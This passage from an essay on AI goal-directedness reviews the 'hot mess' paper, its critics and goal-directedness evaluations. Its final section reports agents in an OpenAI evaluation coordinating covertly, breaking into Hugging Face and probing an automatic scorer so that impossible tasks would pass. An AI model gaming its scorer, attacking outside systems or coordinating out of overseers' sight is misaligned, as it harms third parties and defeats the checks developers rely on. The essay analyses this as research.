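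The first complaint seems right to me. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has zero error-incoherence, but nobody would say it is pursuing a goal. The second complaint is also largely right, for a reason Hägele and colleagues give. They believe the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted, and they worry that where the two differ, the resulting bias would come to dominate the errors as models improve. Their tasks therefore gave models little chance to pursue a wrong goal consistently, which is the failure the hot mess theory predicts will be rare.

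One commenter under the critique thought the premise absurd, since developers are competing to score higher on a benchmark from the research organisation METR that rewards staying coherent over longer and longer tasks. The two trends are compatible, because a model may finish far longer tasks than its predecessors while most of its remaining failures are random. But for someone worried about what capable systems can do, the growing length of the tasks they finish seems more important than how many of their failures are random.

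Other critics objected to the evidence itself. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results can't establish a conclusion about the models tested, because they also fit a hypothesis unrelated to those models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation about long reasoning but holds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a trend in the total would be a poor guide to later models, because developers might quickly eliminate one of the three.

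### How hard does a model try?

Measures of the third property test whether a model steadily works towards an outcome. A model can do this and still fail because it lacks the skill, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures a model's skills separately. It then works out how well the model would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully, and compares that with how well it does. For example, if a model's skills would earn it 80 points and it scores 50, the missing 30 points count against its goal-directedness and not its ability.

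"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they did not make full use of their abilities to pursue the goal they were given. This is different from being random or inconsistent, because a model could rank every outcome consistently and repeat its behaviour exactly, and still leave some of its abilities unused.

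*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) also varied the circumstances of the task. It reports that the agent coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required reaching one goal on the way to another. But harder tasks affected the agent's behaviour, and irrelevant features that looked like goals could draw it off course.

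In all these tests the researchers choose the goal and then measure how well the model serves it. Rajcic and Søgaard argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (August 2025) that this choice can't be objective. They discuss an earlier definition, which counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for something. For example, we might predict a mouse's path through a maze by assuming it is looking for cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every path serves that goal equally well, so by this definition a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random.

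Rajcic and Søgaard grant that measuring skills separately could in theory deal with some of these cases. They find it harder to tell which goal a mouse in a maze has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path may fit all three. Adding a second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify, because each may be reacting to what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

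Shah found the same difficulty in utility functions. The measurements still have some value, because once researchers have fixed a goal and a set of tasks, others can repeat the test and get a similar score. But the score can't show that the model has that goal rather than a similar one that would lead to different behaviour in other situations. It also measures how hard a model works on an assigned task, so a high score may show only that the model follows instructions well.

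### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The best-known evidence of persistence comes from outside these tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky cited this incident in his reply to Shah. Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

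The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and their common aim was to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR cautions that its records were incomplete and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis.

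This is strong evidence of the third property. When one way to get a passing score was blocked, the agents looked for others, for days and across many separate runs. It is also the kind of case that Hägele and colleagues set aside, because the score no longer matched what the developers wanted. From the developers' point of view the failure was systematic, and random variation between agents didn't prevent it. But the incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because only a minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched took part, and one of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

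This evidence has almost no bearing on the axioms, because nobody tested whether the agents could rank all their options, avoided circular preferences or weighed gambles consistently. The agents also spent much of their effort trying to get round a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place. An expected-utility maximiser that falsely believed the check existed might have done the same, and so might an agent with circular preferences about everything except its score.
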